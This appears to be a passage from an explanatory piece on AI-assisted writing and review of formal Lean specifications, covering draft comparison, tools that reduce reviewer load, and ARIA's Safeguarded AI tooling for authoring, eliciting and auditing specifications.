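A general model can also write a draft for a person to review. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for 17 Erdős problems that had no Lean statement. An automated pipeline wrote 18 statements, since one problem had two parts, and Bloom checked each against the original. This saves time and still leaves the decision to someone who knows the problems. But the reviewer might overlook what the draft leaves out, because a missing requirement is harder to notice than a wrong one.

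Software can reduce how much reviewers have to read. Yanahama and Sannai's tool finds the definitions and statements that affect a theorem's meaning and leaves out those that matter only for its proof. For a major theorem about Fourier series, this cut the list from 1,963 items to 5. The average reduction was only 27% for a project on digital signatures, which consists mostly of definitions. Alignment theory also depends heavily on definitions, so the reduction there would probably be closer to that of the signature project. The tool assumes that Lean's libraries are correct, and the researchers counted items instead of measuring reviewers' time.

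A third option is to get several drafts from different people or models and have a proof-only system compare them. The prover can return a concrete case where two drafts differ, and a person can decide that case without reading all the Lean code. As with two kernels, the comparison can't catch an error that both drafts share, and models trained on the same texts may misinterpret a sentence in the same way. If the original description is wrong, as it was for problem 728, all faithful drafts will contain the mistake.

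An important specification is probably best written by a person and machines together. Before seeing any draft, the person describes what the system must do and lists cases it must get right. Two unrelated models then each write a formal version, and a prover compares the versions and tests them against the cases. The person settles the disagreements and reads the specification's consequences. Provers are good at this comparing and testing, but the person still has to catch any omission that both models share.

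### ARIA's tools for authors and auditors

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme plans to build tools for this work, because trust, as Ammann puts it, "concentrates into the specs". In 2026 the programme set out several kinds of tools, including these:

- Authoring tools would let people and AI systems write specifications and world models together, moving between plain language, diagrams and formal text.
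- Elicitation tools would help people work out what they want, including when they find it hard to put into words or when different people each know only part of it.
- Auditing tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

A proof-only system could do much of the auditing, since edge cases and counterexamples follow from the specification itself. Elicitation is meant to find missing requirements, which no prover can supply. For the pump, elicitation might mean interviewing doctors, patients and sensor manufacturers before anyone writes a rule.

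ARIA put the £18 million it had set aside for specialized AI into tooling, which was fully funded by May 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's document sets out aims but doesn't yet offer evidence that such tools help people find more errors. One way to test this would be to plant mistakes in specifications and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without the tools.

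The programme also funds research on whose preferences a specification should reflect. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may accept different risks from the same pump, and Ammann wants methods for such groups to deliberate and reach a compromise. A prover can work out what each proposed limit would allow, but the people affected have to decide how much risk is acceptable.
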